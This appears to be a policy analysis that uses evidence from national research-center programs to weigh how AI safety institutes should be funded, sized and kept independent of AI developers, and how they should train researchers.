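A German cluster may have 25 lead researchers. They can combine skills that no single group has, but they also have to coordinate their work, share unpublished ideas and settle disagreements. Hottenrott and colleagues could not tell whether the clusters succeeded because they created new collaborations or because they put more money into existing ones. If money alone produced the results, a funder could give it to existing groups and save the cost of managing a center.

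Freedom to take risks is the hardest mechanism to test. Researchers with many years of secure funding can take on projects that may fail, because they will not lose their next grant over one failure. If they use that freedom, they should produce more failures and more major successes, so highly cited papers should increase faster than papers in general. The German cluster results fit this pattern, but better recruitment or equipment could also explain them. Hottenrott and colleagues did not measure risk or novelty and recommend that future studies do.

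A center grant may also change how researchers use money they already have. In Norway, where center grants supplied only about a fifth of the centers' income, any large improvement in research probably came partly from directing the other four fifths toward common goals. There are signs of this in Germany, where Schubert and colleagues found that universities with clusters came to publish in a narrower range of fields. Each additional cluster raised engineering's share of a university's papers by about 1.6 percentage points. But Hottenrott and colleagues found no decline in other subjects in the regions they studied, so a center's growth does not necessarily reduce research in other subjects.

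The last possibility is that the award changes a center's reputation more than its research. In Italy, first-year enrollment in the winning departments rose 13 percent within three years, and the effect was strongest among high-achieving students. Frattola attributes this largely to the "excellent" label. Researchers may also respond to a label by reading and citing work they would otherwise have missed. Papers on other subjects from the German winning regions did not gain citations, which suggests that prestige did not spread to all research in those regions. But the clusters' own subjects may still have gained prestige, and none of these studies rules that out.

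### What carries over to alignment research

The findings on staff and equipment probably apply best to AI safety institutes. Much alignment research consists of running experiments on AI models, which requires computing power and engineers. In that respect it resembles the laboratory sciences in which the Italian awards raised output per person. An institute that gives several alignment teams shared computing and engineering support could plausibly raise their output per person too.

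Recruitment is a weaker argument for a new institute, because experienced alignment researchers are scarce. If an institute hires them from universities or other nonprofit groups, it will publish more papers, but the field's total output will stay much the same. It adds more to the field if it recruits people from other subjects or from work on making AI more powerful. An evaluator should therefore record what recruits did before they joined, and measure the whole field's output as well as the institute's.

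The measures of quality apply poorly to alignment research, a young field with few journals of its own. Researchers often publish their work as online preprints, conference papers, company reports or forum posts, many of which conventional databases leave out. A database without a category for alignment would rank alignment papers against AI research in general, where a popular new model can attract far more citations than careful work on a neglected risk.

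Hottenrott and colleagues' keyword search would solve part of this problem, since 3D printing had no category of its own either. An evaluator could list alignment terms and search for them in preprints and reports as well as journals. But alignment researchers are still inventing their vocabulary, whereas industrial standards had already fixed much of the vocabulary of 3D printing. If a funder rewards the use of certain terms, researchers will also soon use them more often in abstracts.

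Much of the work also takes place in companies. A frontier developer may adopt an outside researcher's method, or find that it fails, without making either public. In 3D printing, patents recorded some of what firms did with university research. Patents appear to be uncommon in alignment, and Hottenrott and colleagues note that evaluators will need other indicators in such fields.

Even with complete data, citation counts could be misleading. In a small field, a few well-known groups can set the agenda, and a paper may be highly cited because many people are working on the same question that year. Researchers also cite methods to show that they do not work. A government institute could add to the problem because its grants and endorsements influence which topics are fashionable. If it funds a topic heavily and citations to that topic rise, this shows that it can influence researchers, but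 not that AI systems have become more likely to do what people intend.

Citations also accumulate slowly, so an alignment institute that waited eight years to count them would be judging research on models that had long been out of use.

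## One large center or many smaller grants

Comparing researchers who won a large award with researchers who did not can show that the award helped, but not whether the same money would have achieved more if split into smaller awards. A government with £50 million for AI safety research could build one center or give ten groups £5 million each. The better choice depends on how a group's output changes as its budget grows. If doubling the budget less than doubles the output, the group has diminishing marginal returns, and the funder gains by making more, smaller awards. But if the work is impossible below a certain budget, small awards may achieve almost nothing.

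### The case for spreading money

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared the grants that 12,720 researchers in Québec received between 1998 and 2012 with the papers they published between 2000 and 2013. The study divided shared grants equally among their holders. In health and the social sciences, about 20 percent of the researchers held 80 percent of the money.

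The study assumes that output is proportional to funding raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means doubling the funding doubles the output, and a lower exponent means diminishing returns. For the number of articles, the exponent was 0.25 in health, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in the social sciences. With an exponent of 0.32, a researcher with twice the funding publishes only about 25 percent more articles.

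These exponents depend heavily on a few unusual researchers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed them, the exponent for articles in natural sciences and engineering rose to 0.92, which is close to constant returns. For highly cited articles in the same field it rose to 1.22, which means doubling the money would more than double the output. Most of the other exponents stayed well below 1. But many of the people removed were the best-funded researchers in the province, who matter most to an argument about concentration. In natural sciences and engineering, the top 20 had 40 times as much funding as the rest and published five times as many papers as the average researcher.

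Part of that gap may not be real. Many of the top 20 in this field were deans and department heads. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that such people may lend their reputation to an application while their colleagues spend the money and write the papers. The study would then attribute the funding to the dean and the papers to the colleagues.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, all of whom held individual grants from the country's natural sciences and engineering council. It estimated how four measures of output scaled with funding in each field, giving 12 main exponents. Eleven were below 1, which indicates diminishing returns, but only seven were low enough to rule out constant returns.

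Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on twice the average grant with two researchers on average grants. The pair produced 20 percent more highly cited articles, and the better-funded researcher's most cited article received 14 percent fewer citations than the pair's. Researchers with the same funding differed so much that funding a second researcher was worth more than doubling the first one's grant. When researchers' grants increased in the next funding period, their output did not predictably increase. This is better evidence than a comparison between people because it follows the same researchers over time.

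Both Canadian studies measure what happens when one professor gets more money. A center divides its budget among many professors, so a £50 million center with ten groups may be more like ten separate grants than one large one. Its disadvantage would then come mainly from the effort of coordinating the groups, which neither study measured.

### The case for concentrating it

Hicks and Katz (2011), in *Equity and Excellence in Research Funding*, note that a few researchers produce a very large share of important work. They argue that because people dislike extreme inequality, committees that believe they are funding on merit still give the best researchers less than their performance would justify, which weakens the incentive to excel. Their earlier summary, *Research Performance and Resource Allocation* (2009), suggests remedies that include awarding prizes and making small, separate funding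 decisions through many competitions, which together might produce a more unequal distribution than any single committee would approve.

Diminishing returns do not rule this argument out. Suppose one group produces twice as much as another from the same sum, and both have an exponent of 0.7. The funder gets the most output by giving the better group about ten times as much money. With an exponent of 0.4, the ratio is still about three to one. A difference in ability can therefore justify a larger difference in funding, if the funder can identify the better group.

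The evidence on that condition is mixed. Fortin and Currie found that researchers' past output predicted their later output well, whether or not their funding changed. But they also cite an analysis of American health grants in which reviewers' scores did not correlate strongly with later productivity. Differences in output also partly reflect differences in funding. A researcher who already has most of the money in a field will look exceptional even if others could have used it equally well.

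*Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) examined 57 Danish centers of excellence and about 11,200 of their publications from 1993 to 2011. The table groups the centers' annual results by grant size. A citation score of 2 means twice the average for papers of the same field, type and year.

| Annual center grant | Mean citation score | Median citation score | Mean share of papers in the top 10% |
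|---|---|---|---|
| Under €0.86m | 2.02 | 1.28 | 23% |
| €0.86–1.10m | 1.60 | 1.39 | 21% |
| €1.10–1.46m | 2.65 | 1.76 | 32% |
| Over €1.46m | 1.96 | 1.72 | 30% |

After adjusting for each center's earlier performance, Bloch and colleagues estimated that citation scores rise with grant size and peak at about €1.45 million a year. This is the best available estimate of an ideal center size, but it is fragile because a few extremely popular papers can raise an average citation score, and 14 of the 26 highest annual scores came from centers just below the estimated peak. The same analysis found that size had no effect on the share of papers in the top 10 percent, a measure much less sensitive to such papers.

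The estimate also leaves out much of the centers' funding. Over a five-year term, centers typically raised almost as much from other sources as they received from the center grant. A center with a grant of the supposed ideal size may therefore have been spending nearly twice that amount.

The largest centers performed best early on, but their citation scores fell in the last three years of their grants, when size no longer made a clear difference. Bloch and colleagues suggest that large centers are harder to coordinate. The funder may also have given the largest grants to groups at the height of their success, since papers from a center's first year mostly report work that began before the grant. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also omits most centers in computer science, the humanities and the social sciences because the citation database covers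 those subjects poorly. These limitations make its optimum a poor basis for setting an AI institute's budget.

### Work with a minimum scale

Some research needs a large investment before it can produce anything. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples. Ordinary laboratories may have a much lower threshold. Fortin and Currie's data weakly suggest that output doesn't respond to funding until a grant reaches roughly C$16,000–25,000 a year.

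An invented example shows how much such a threshold can matter. Suppose a group's output equals its usable money, in millions of pounds, raised to the power 0.7. This exponent is close to the one found in a study of 720 American bioscientists, cited by Mongeon and colleagues, in which a 10 percent larger laboratory budget produced 7.5 percent more articles. The funder has £50 million. In the right-hand column, each group must spend £4 million on computing and security before starting work.

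| Awards (invented figures) | Output with no startup cost | Output with a £4m startup cost per group |
|---|---|---|
| One of £50m | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| Four of £12.5m | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| Ten of £5m | 30.9 | 10.0 |

Ten small awards would produce twice as much as one large one if there were no startup cost. But the startup cost leaves each small group only £1 million for research, so the single center produces more. This happens whenever the startup cost exceeds about £3.3 million, or two thirds of a small award. A modest startup cost is therefore not enough to justify funding only one center.

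The ideal award in this example is about £13 million, which is the £4 million startup cost divided by one minus the exponent, or 0.3. Four centers come close to that size, so a single center is not the best option even with the startup cost. Real choices are more complicated because groups differ in ability, may duplicate each other's work, and may learn from each other when they share a building.

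The funder could also pay for the computing and security once and let ten groups share them. If the shared facility cost £4 million, the groups would have £46 million left for research and their total output would be 29.1, almost as much as with no startup cost. A facility for ten groups would probably cost more than a facility for one, but even at £20 million, total output would be 21.6, more than four separate centers would produce.

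### When the US health agency should create a center

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long had to choose between centers and other grants. Congress sometimes ordered it to create centers for particular diseases when the agency thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Those disputes led to the Institute of Medicine's *NIH Extramural Center Programs* (2004), which proposes questions to ask before starting a center program. The main ones are:

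| Question | A center may be right if | Another grant is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem important enough? | The agency has made it a high priority | It is a lower priority |
| Does the work need shared resources? | It relies on specialized resources that project budgets cannot easily cover | Ordinary university services are enough |
| Are there enough researchers? | Strong groups would compete for the awards | There are few researchers and little prospect of more |
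| Does the field need coordination? | Scattered findings leave critical gaps | Individual grants are already producing rapid progress |
| Does the problem need several disciplines? | Most current work stays within one discipline | Researchers already work across disciplines |
| Does training need to change? | Existing training is too narrow | Existing training provides the necessary skills |

Two further questions ask whether research addresses the problems that doctors face and whether doctors use the findings.

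The Institute of Medicine also distinguishes between two kinds of center award. A research center award pays for research projects as well as shared services. An infrastructure award pays only for services, such as equipment and technicians, and the researchers who use them bring their own grants. Infrastructure awards are like the shared facility in the invented example, and they make sense if enough researchers nearby already have funded projects. Researchers can also have both center funding and their own grants. When NIH invited applications for autism centers, it expected project leaders to hold their own independently reviewed grants and did not want a center to be their main source of money.

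These questions are sensible, but the Institute of Medicine based them on the reasons NIH had given for its existing centers and on its own judgment, not on a comparison of results. It also found that NIH used the word "center" so inconsistently that centers were hard to compare with other grants.

### Which safety work needs scale

Testing unreleased AI models has high startup costs. Each testing group needs an agreement with the developer, secure systems to protect the model and the test results, and engineers to run the tests. Ten small groups would pay most of these costs ten times, and a developer reluctant to share a model with one outside group is unlikely to share it with ten. Computing costs are also high. The AI Security Institute argues that tests of AI agents must account for how much computing power the agent uses, because agents can do more with more of it. A test on a small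 budget could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Different parts of testing can happen in different places. Chemists with a small grant could write test questions like those in DualChem, and an institute could run them on an unreleased model. The outside group would need expertise and a secure way to send the questions, but not access to the model.

Theoretical alignment work is at the other extreme. A researcher trying to define honesty mathematically, or to prove that a training method has some property, may need little beyond a salary and colleagues to argue with. Bloch and colleagues report that reviews of research groups tend to find a minimum useful size of five to eight people, but no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. They also describe Ida and Fukuzawa's difference-in-differences study of Japanese centers, which found that citations increased in three of eight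 fields, including information science, but decreased in mathematics and physics. The summary does not explain the decrease, and alignment theory is a different subject, but the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that theorists benefit from a large center.

Experimental alignment research falls in between. Researchers who study open-weight models do not need a company's permission, and separate groups could share computing power and engineers without joining one center. The Institute of Medicine's criteria would support an infrastructure award here if enough funded groups would use the shared resources.

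### Shared equipment can arrive late

In 2021 the Canadian government set aside C$40 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada to expand the shared computing available to AI researchers, including those in the national AI chairs program. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found that most of the project ran one to two years late.

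The first step, asking suppliers what they could offer, took only three months longer than planned. Requests for formal bids ran at least a year late, and the choice of systems was 21 months late. Preparing the data center took up to two years longer than planned, and hiring took a year longer. The project was due to finish by mid-2023, but some work continued until early 2025.

The evaluators attribute the main delays to the number of organizations involved in purchasing and the limited supply of equipment. The partners lost more time connecting the systems and agreeing on how to divide the processors. The three national AI institutes wanted access quickly, but the Alliance and the government required extra steps to ensure coordination and fairness. Interviewees complained that nobody had explained the approval times clearly in advance. The spread of large language models increased demand,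 and those involved came to see the project as a stopgap. In 2024 the government announced a further C$2 billion for AI computing.

Separate purchases might also have been slow, since the processor shortage would have delayed any buyer. The evaluation does not estimate how long the three institutes would have taken on their own, so it does not show how much of the delay came from sharing. It does show that a funder should not assume a shared facility will be ready when the research grants begin. In the invented example, if ten groups on five-year grants could do nothing until a £4 million facility opened two years late, their output would fall by about two fifths, from 29.1 to 17.5, slightly below that of four separate centers. A funder could reduce that risk by renting commercial computing until the shared system is ready.

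### How the British institute combines the two

The UK's AI Security Institute combines in-house testing and research with smaller grants to outside researchers. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for the institute's testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not include a timescale or the amount that would go to outside researchers.

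The outside grants are much smaller than the center grants in the Danish study. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the program's budget as £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. Another program made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks. A separate fund, the Alignment Project, offers up to £1 million.

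The Challenge Fund also connects outside researchers to the institute. Shortlisted applicants develop their full proposals with a member of its research staff, and the institute may provide extra money or computing case by case. This gives small projects access to expertise they could not afford to hire, though not necessarily to unreleased models.

A grant of £200,000 cannot support a group of five to eight researchers for long, so it is better suited to adding a project to an existing group than to creating a new one. The payment rules also favor established organizations. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. If the institute wants new groups to enter the field, paying more of them in advance may matter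 as much as the size of the grant.

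## Ties to industry and independence from it

Many of the older programs were designed to get companies to contribute money and equipment to research centers, partly to share the cost and partly because companies that help pay for research are more likely to use it. Evaluators have therefore tried to measure what companies gain from public research centers. An AI safety institute also wants companies to use its work, but part of that work is finding faults in their products.

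### French clusters and the firms around them

The best causal evidence comes from the French LabEx clusters. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) examines spillovers, the benefits of research to organizations that did not pay for it. It estimates that each euro the program spent on academic research led nearby firms to spend another €0.81 on their own research and development.

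The researchers first had to work out which firms a cluster could plausibly help. Earlier studies usually relied on a university's patents, or on patents that cite its papers, and so missed research that no company had used yet. The researchers instead used scientific journals, as described in the working-paper version (Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022). For each journal, they multiplied the share of the cluster's papers that appeared there by the share of the journal's citations that came from a given industry, then added up the results for all journals.

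Suppose a cluster publishes 60 percent of its papers in an electronics journal and 40 percent in a materials journal. Makers of communication equipment account for 30 percent of the citations to the first journal and 10 percent of those to the second, so their closeness to the cluster is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.22. Food manufacturers account for none of the citations to the first journal and 2 percent of those to the second, so their closeness is 0.008. If the cluster received €8 million, the equipment makers' exposure would be €1.76 million and the food manufacturers' €64,000. The study added up these amounts for every industry in each commuting zone, an area in which most residents also work.

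A difference-in-differences analysis then compared firms with high and low exposure before and after the awards, adjusting for area-wide changes such as a local boom. In the 2022 version, the most exposed quarter of firms increased their spending on research staff by over 20 percent relative to the least exposed quarter. More exposed industries also opened more new plants and produced more patents. The published version also reports that the average quality of patents rose.

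Clusters might have won because they were near industries that were about to grow anyway. To test this, Bergeaud and colleagues obtained the jury's grades for the 436 proposals, including the rejected ones, and used them to simulate other possible outcomes of the competition. Firms' research spending followed the money that clusters actually received, but not the simulated awards. The jury also had no information about local industries when it graded the proposals.

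These checks make the result fairly convincing, but the €0.81 measures extra spending, not the value of what firms discovered. It is also a local estimate, so if a company moved a research team from elsewhere in France to be near a cluster, the move would count as a gain even though the country as a whole gained nothing. The French research ministry, which has an interest in showing that its funding works, helped pay for the study.

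The study also examined how the clusters' research reached firms, and contracts appear to have mattered most. In reports from 2012, 75 percent of the clusters mentioned contracts with companies, such as joint projects, patent licenses or shared supervision of doctoral students. About half mentioned people moving into companies or starting new ones, and 30 percent mentioned informal contact at events. Because these reports describe plans from the start of the program, the researchers also checked what happened afterwards. Firms with more exposure to the program signed more agreements to supervise doctoral students jointly, did more contract research with public laboratories and hired more researchers from the public sector.

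Public laboratories can produce spillovers even when the government did not choose their sites for links to industry. *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes* studied the US National Laboratories of the 1940s and 1950s, whose sites the government chose largely for security and political reasons. Compared with runner-up sites, counties that got a laboratory had a large and lasting increase in patents by inventors outside the laboratory, and those patents shifted toward the laboratory's fields. A safety institute could therefore benefit companies without letting them help run it, though these results come from a very different period and kind of research.

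### Companies that hire Fraunhofer institutes

Germany's Fraunhofer institutes earn much of their income from company contracts, so their effect on clients matters more to them than it does to a university cluster. Comin, Licht and colleagues (2019), in *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations*, matched Fraunhofer's confidential project records with a survey that follows German firms over time. They found that a contract 1 percent larger raised a firm's sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects added up to 18 percent higher sales and 12 percent higher productivity. The gains were larger for firms that returned often and for firms that hired an institute to develop new technology rather than to help them use existing technology.

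Growing firms can afford more research contracts, so sales growth may lead to contracts as well as result from them. Economists often address this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects a firm's sales only by changing how much it spends on contracts. Comin and colleagues had no natural experiment to provide one, so they constructed instruments from statistical patterns in the data. This method can separate cause from effect if its assumptions hold, but they are harder to check than those behind a comparison with rejected applicants.

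The estimates are also suspiciously large, so the study is better evidence that Fraunhofer contracts help firms than of how much they help. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a contract 10 percent larger would add 13 percentage points to a firm's annual sales growth, which is hard to believe. Comin and colleagues also calculate that if Fraunhofer doubled its income from industry, at a cost to companies of €0.68 billion, productivity across the German economy would rise by 0.55 percent. That is worth more than €16 billion a year in an economy that produces over €3 trillion.

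### What member companies reported

The evidence on the American Engineering Research Centers comes from a survey of member companies at 18 centers, which the NSF commissioned and Parker (1997) reports in *The Engineering Research Centers (ERC) Program*. Of the 497 company representatives contacted, 355 gave usable answers. About nine in ten said their firm had benefited. The most common benefit was access to new ideas or technology (84 percent), followed by technical advice (63 percent). Only 40 percent had hired a center's students or graduates, but those firms valued the hires more than anything else they got from the center. Nearly a quarter of all firms had developed a new product or process because of their involvement.

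The centers supplied the names of the people to survey. More than two thirds of these people also prepared the budget or the case for renewing their firm's membership, so a low score would have cast doubt on their own recommendations. The survey had no comparison group of similar firms, so it can't measure what the centers added, only what members valued.

It found that companies with more say over a center's research agenda reported more benefit from the center, which is particularly relevant to safety institutes.

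| Company's influence on the agenda | Average benefit (1 = little or none, 4 = a great deal) | Share reporting a great deal of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 2.1 | 7% |
| Some | 2.7 | 12% |
| A moderate amount | 3.2 | 32% |
| A great deal | 3.5 | 48% |

The relationship could run in either direction, since a company that finds a center useful will probably get more involved in running it. Because of this pattern, Parker was concerned that companies were losing influence. Thirty-one percent reported having little or none, up from 16 percent in GAO's 1988 survey. The concern makes sense for a program meant to make American companies more competitive.

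### Why success means something different for a safety institute

A safety institute needs companies to adopt its methods too. New safeguards and better tests for dangerous capabilities do little good unless developers use them. The French evidence suggests that formal agreements and staff exchanges are good ways to achieve this, probably better than only publishing papers.

The share of an institute's findings that companies adopt is a poor measure of its success when companies can choose which findings to accept. Suppose an institute reports ten weaknesses in a model, and the developer fixes the nine that are easy to fix but disputes the tenth, whose fix would delay the model's release by months. The adoption rate is 90 percent, even if the tenth weakness is more dangerous than the other nine combined. An institute that looked only for easily fixed problems could reach 100 percent. A safety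 institute must therefore be able to publish findings that a company would prefer to keep private, and to keep working on a problem after the company has lost interest.

Companies that pay for university research often ask to see papers before publication so they can protect trade secrets or apply for patents. A safety institute can reasonably agree in its contracts to remove trade secrets, and it should sometimes remove details that would help an attacker, but it cannot let a company remove findings because they are embarrassing.

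Reviews of drug research have repeatedly found that company-funded studies reach conclusions favorable to the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. A sponsor can cause this without falsifying data, by choosing a weak treatment for comparison or paying only for studies that are likely to succeed. Some of the gap may also arise because companies test drugs that already look promising. AI testing involves similar choices, such as how long testers are allowed to work with a model or which version they receive.

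Financial auditing is a closer parallel, because companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. In the United States, a public board, the PCAOB, must inspect the largest audit firms every year and publish reports on its findings. Even so, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect the board is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. This pressure is suspected rather than measured, but it suggests that a public overseer will also need protection from pressure.

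### How institutes come to depend on developers

AI safety institutes depend on companies, most basically, for access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. The official explanation, reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

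The American government reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, quotes him as saying that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

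Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding. The episode shows that the institute could lose access without having done anything wrong, and that a foreign government can be as much of an obstacle as a company. It also makes it more likely that testers, knowing they can lose access, will soften a report to protect the next test, even if nobody has threatened them.

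The second form of dependence is on company resources, which need not be cash. Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, pledged $250 million worth of computing to British AI safety research in October 2026, and companies also contribute to the British institute's Alignment Project. Computing credits can be more restrictive than money because the company decides where the recipient may spend them. A laboratory given £1 million in credits for a single company's models can't use them to hire people or change suppliers.

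Finally, people who test AI models may hope to work for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a revolving door between AI companies, nonprofit evaluators and the charities that fund them. For example, Page Hedley, who heads the nonprofit Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such links do not show that anyone's findings are biased, and former employees may know where to look for problems. Future jobs are probably the greater risk, since testers have more to gain from pleasing a possible employer than a former one.

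Movement of staff was also one of the ways French research reached companies, so an institute would lose something by preventing it altogether, since a tester who joins a developer may bring better methods along. But the institute can seldom tell whether the prospect of the job influenced the tester's earlier work.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies for both models and resources. The government announced the lab in October 2026 and promised it £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits and give the lab access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and the British company Basecamp Research will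 share its biological models.

The lab will first work to detect new biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to attract charitable funding as well. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement did not specify a director, a site, a start date or how long the public money would last.

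Companies could supply up to two thirds of the headline £300 million, with a third coming from each of the two main donors. The Engineering Research Centers relied much less on any one company. Parker reports that 21 centers received $53.7 million from companies in 1994–95, about 30 percent of their combined income. Less than a third of that was cash. This support came from 523 companies or industry groups, and the average center had about 34 such partnerships. Most centers could probably survive losing a partner, but the Biosecurity Lab would have to change its plans substantially if OpenAI or Anthropic left.

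The comparison depends on what the credits are worth, which the announcement does not explain. If the companies value them at the price customers pay, supplying them may cost the companies much less than £200 million. The lab also benefits only to the extent that it would otherwise have bought the same services. Credits cannot pay biologists or build a laboratory, so the £100 million of public money will have to cover most of those costs.

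The best argument for the partnership is that the lab needs the most capable models, which a public body cannot build. It may not be able to buy them either, because developers restrict who can use their strongest systems for sensitive biological work. The credits leave more public money for scientists, and the companies' engineers know how to get the most out of their own models. The companies and the public also have largely the same interests in vaccines and early detection. If a company's model helps design a successful vaccine, the public benefits and the company gets valuable advertising. The French evidence suggests that such formal collaborations are a good way to connect public and private research.

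The best argument against accepting donated credits is that donors can gain influence without trying to. Researchers will build their tools around the donors' models, which will become harder to replace each year. When the credits run out, the companies will decide whether to renew them, knowing what the lab has published in the meantime. If a researcher then suspects that a donor's model gives dangerous help to someone designing a pathogen, studying this properly would mean challenging a company that supplies a third of the lab's resources. The researcher might choose another project instead, and no outside evaluator could detect that this had happened.

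How serious this conflict of interest is depends on what the lab is asked to do. The case for using company resources is convincing for vaccine development, where outsiders can test the product and would eventually discover a bad result. It is much weaker for judging whether the donors' own models are dangerous. The government could limit the conflict by giving that task to another body and funding it entirely with public money. The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate, although it needs the same companies' permission to test their unreleased models.

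### Proposed safeguards

In September 2026, over 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that these evaluators should have full control over what they write, and that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organization, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. It also calls for companies to admit several organizations with different expertise, and for evaluators to disclose what access they had and on what terms.

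These conditions would prevent the most obvious conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the forum's more detailed rules. The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules also cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. Better disclosure could fix most of these problems, but the last would remain as long as the company decides who may test its models.

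The companies also choose their auditors under a voluntary American agreement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. The agreement sets no date for finishing the audits. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company has a reason to avoid auditors known to be strict. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, raised this concern in comments quoted in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency.

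The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes ending the direct relationship between companies and their auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors that met minimum standards. Companies that joined would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. Strict auditors would have less reason to fear losing business, because companies could not switch to another auditor.

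This is the most promising proposal for dealing with company money, but companies would join by choice, so one that expected a bad result could stay out. Neutral assignment also works only if there are enough good auditors. If three organizations can test a model's ability to help make biological weapons, and two of them use the developer's credits, the clearinghouse has little to choose from. The federation hopes steady funding will attract new auditors, but that would take time.

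The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of the government of the day. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence, and proposes that the government oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. But a politically appointed official could still favor certain auditors or discourage an awkward audit. The doubts about the PCAOB are relevant because the federation cites the accreditation of financial auditors as a model.

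Another proposal would keep the money outside government. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set standards for assessors and approve their methods. Sharing the funding would make each assessor less dependent on any one company, but companies as a group could still object to strict standards or stop contributing.

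Legal requirements could do more to secure access to models than a clearinghouse or a shared fund, neither of which guarantees it. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), under the European Union's code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give outside evaluators free access for testing. The code carries more weight than an ordinary pledge because it is guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act, but evaluators still need enough time and information to make the access useful.

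A government can also protect an institute through the terms of its partnerships. For the Biosecurity Lab, it could publish the agreements, fix the amount and duration of the credits in advance, and bar the companies from withdrawing them because of a research finding. It could also reserve some of the £100 million for computing and models from other suppliers. That would make the lab slightly less efficient at first, but the lab would have other suppliers to use if a partnership ended.

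For staff, the simplest rule is that anyone negotiating a job with a developer must say so immediately and stop working on that developer's models. A waiting period before testers can join a company they have tested would offer more protection, but it would make the institute less attractive to people who expect to move between the public and private sectors. To compensate, the institute would probably have to offer higher salaries or pay people while they wait.

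## Training and keeping researchers

A program can increase a country's supply of researchers by training new ones, attracting established ones from elsewhere, or persuading current ones to stay, for example with higher salaries. Program reports often combine these three effects under a word such as "talent", although their value differs and each needs different evidence.

Suppose an institute has 30 AI safety researchers. It taught the subject to ten physicists, recruited ten established safety researchers from abroad, and persuaded ten more to turn down similar jobs in other countries. The country has 30 more safety researchers than it would otherwise have had, but the world has only ten more. A national government may reasonably care about all 30, while someone who wants alignment research to advance anywhere should care mostly about the physicists.

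### What employers thought of center graduates

By 1996, students involved in the US Engineering Research Centers had earned 1,808 bachelor's, 1,677 master's and 1,587 doctoral degrees. To find out whether the centers had made them better engineers, the NSF hired Abt Associates to survey former students and their employers, and Parker reports the results.

The survey covered people with master's or doctoral degrees who had spent at least two years in one of the first 14 centers. Abt contacted 720 of them, and 554 named their supervisors and gave Abt permission to interview them. A written questionnaire was completed by 433 graduates, and 477 supervisors completed a short telephone interview.

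Supervisors compared each graduate with peers in the same organization on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". Representatives of the centers' member companies that had hired students or graduates made the same comparison in a separate survey. The table shows how many in each group chose "somewhat better" or "much better".

| Ability | Supervisors | Company representatives |
|---|---|---|
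| Overall preparedness | 89% | 80% |
| Depth of technical understanding | 85% | 80% |
| Contribution to technical work | 85% | 77% |
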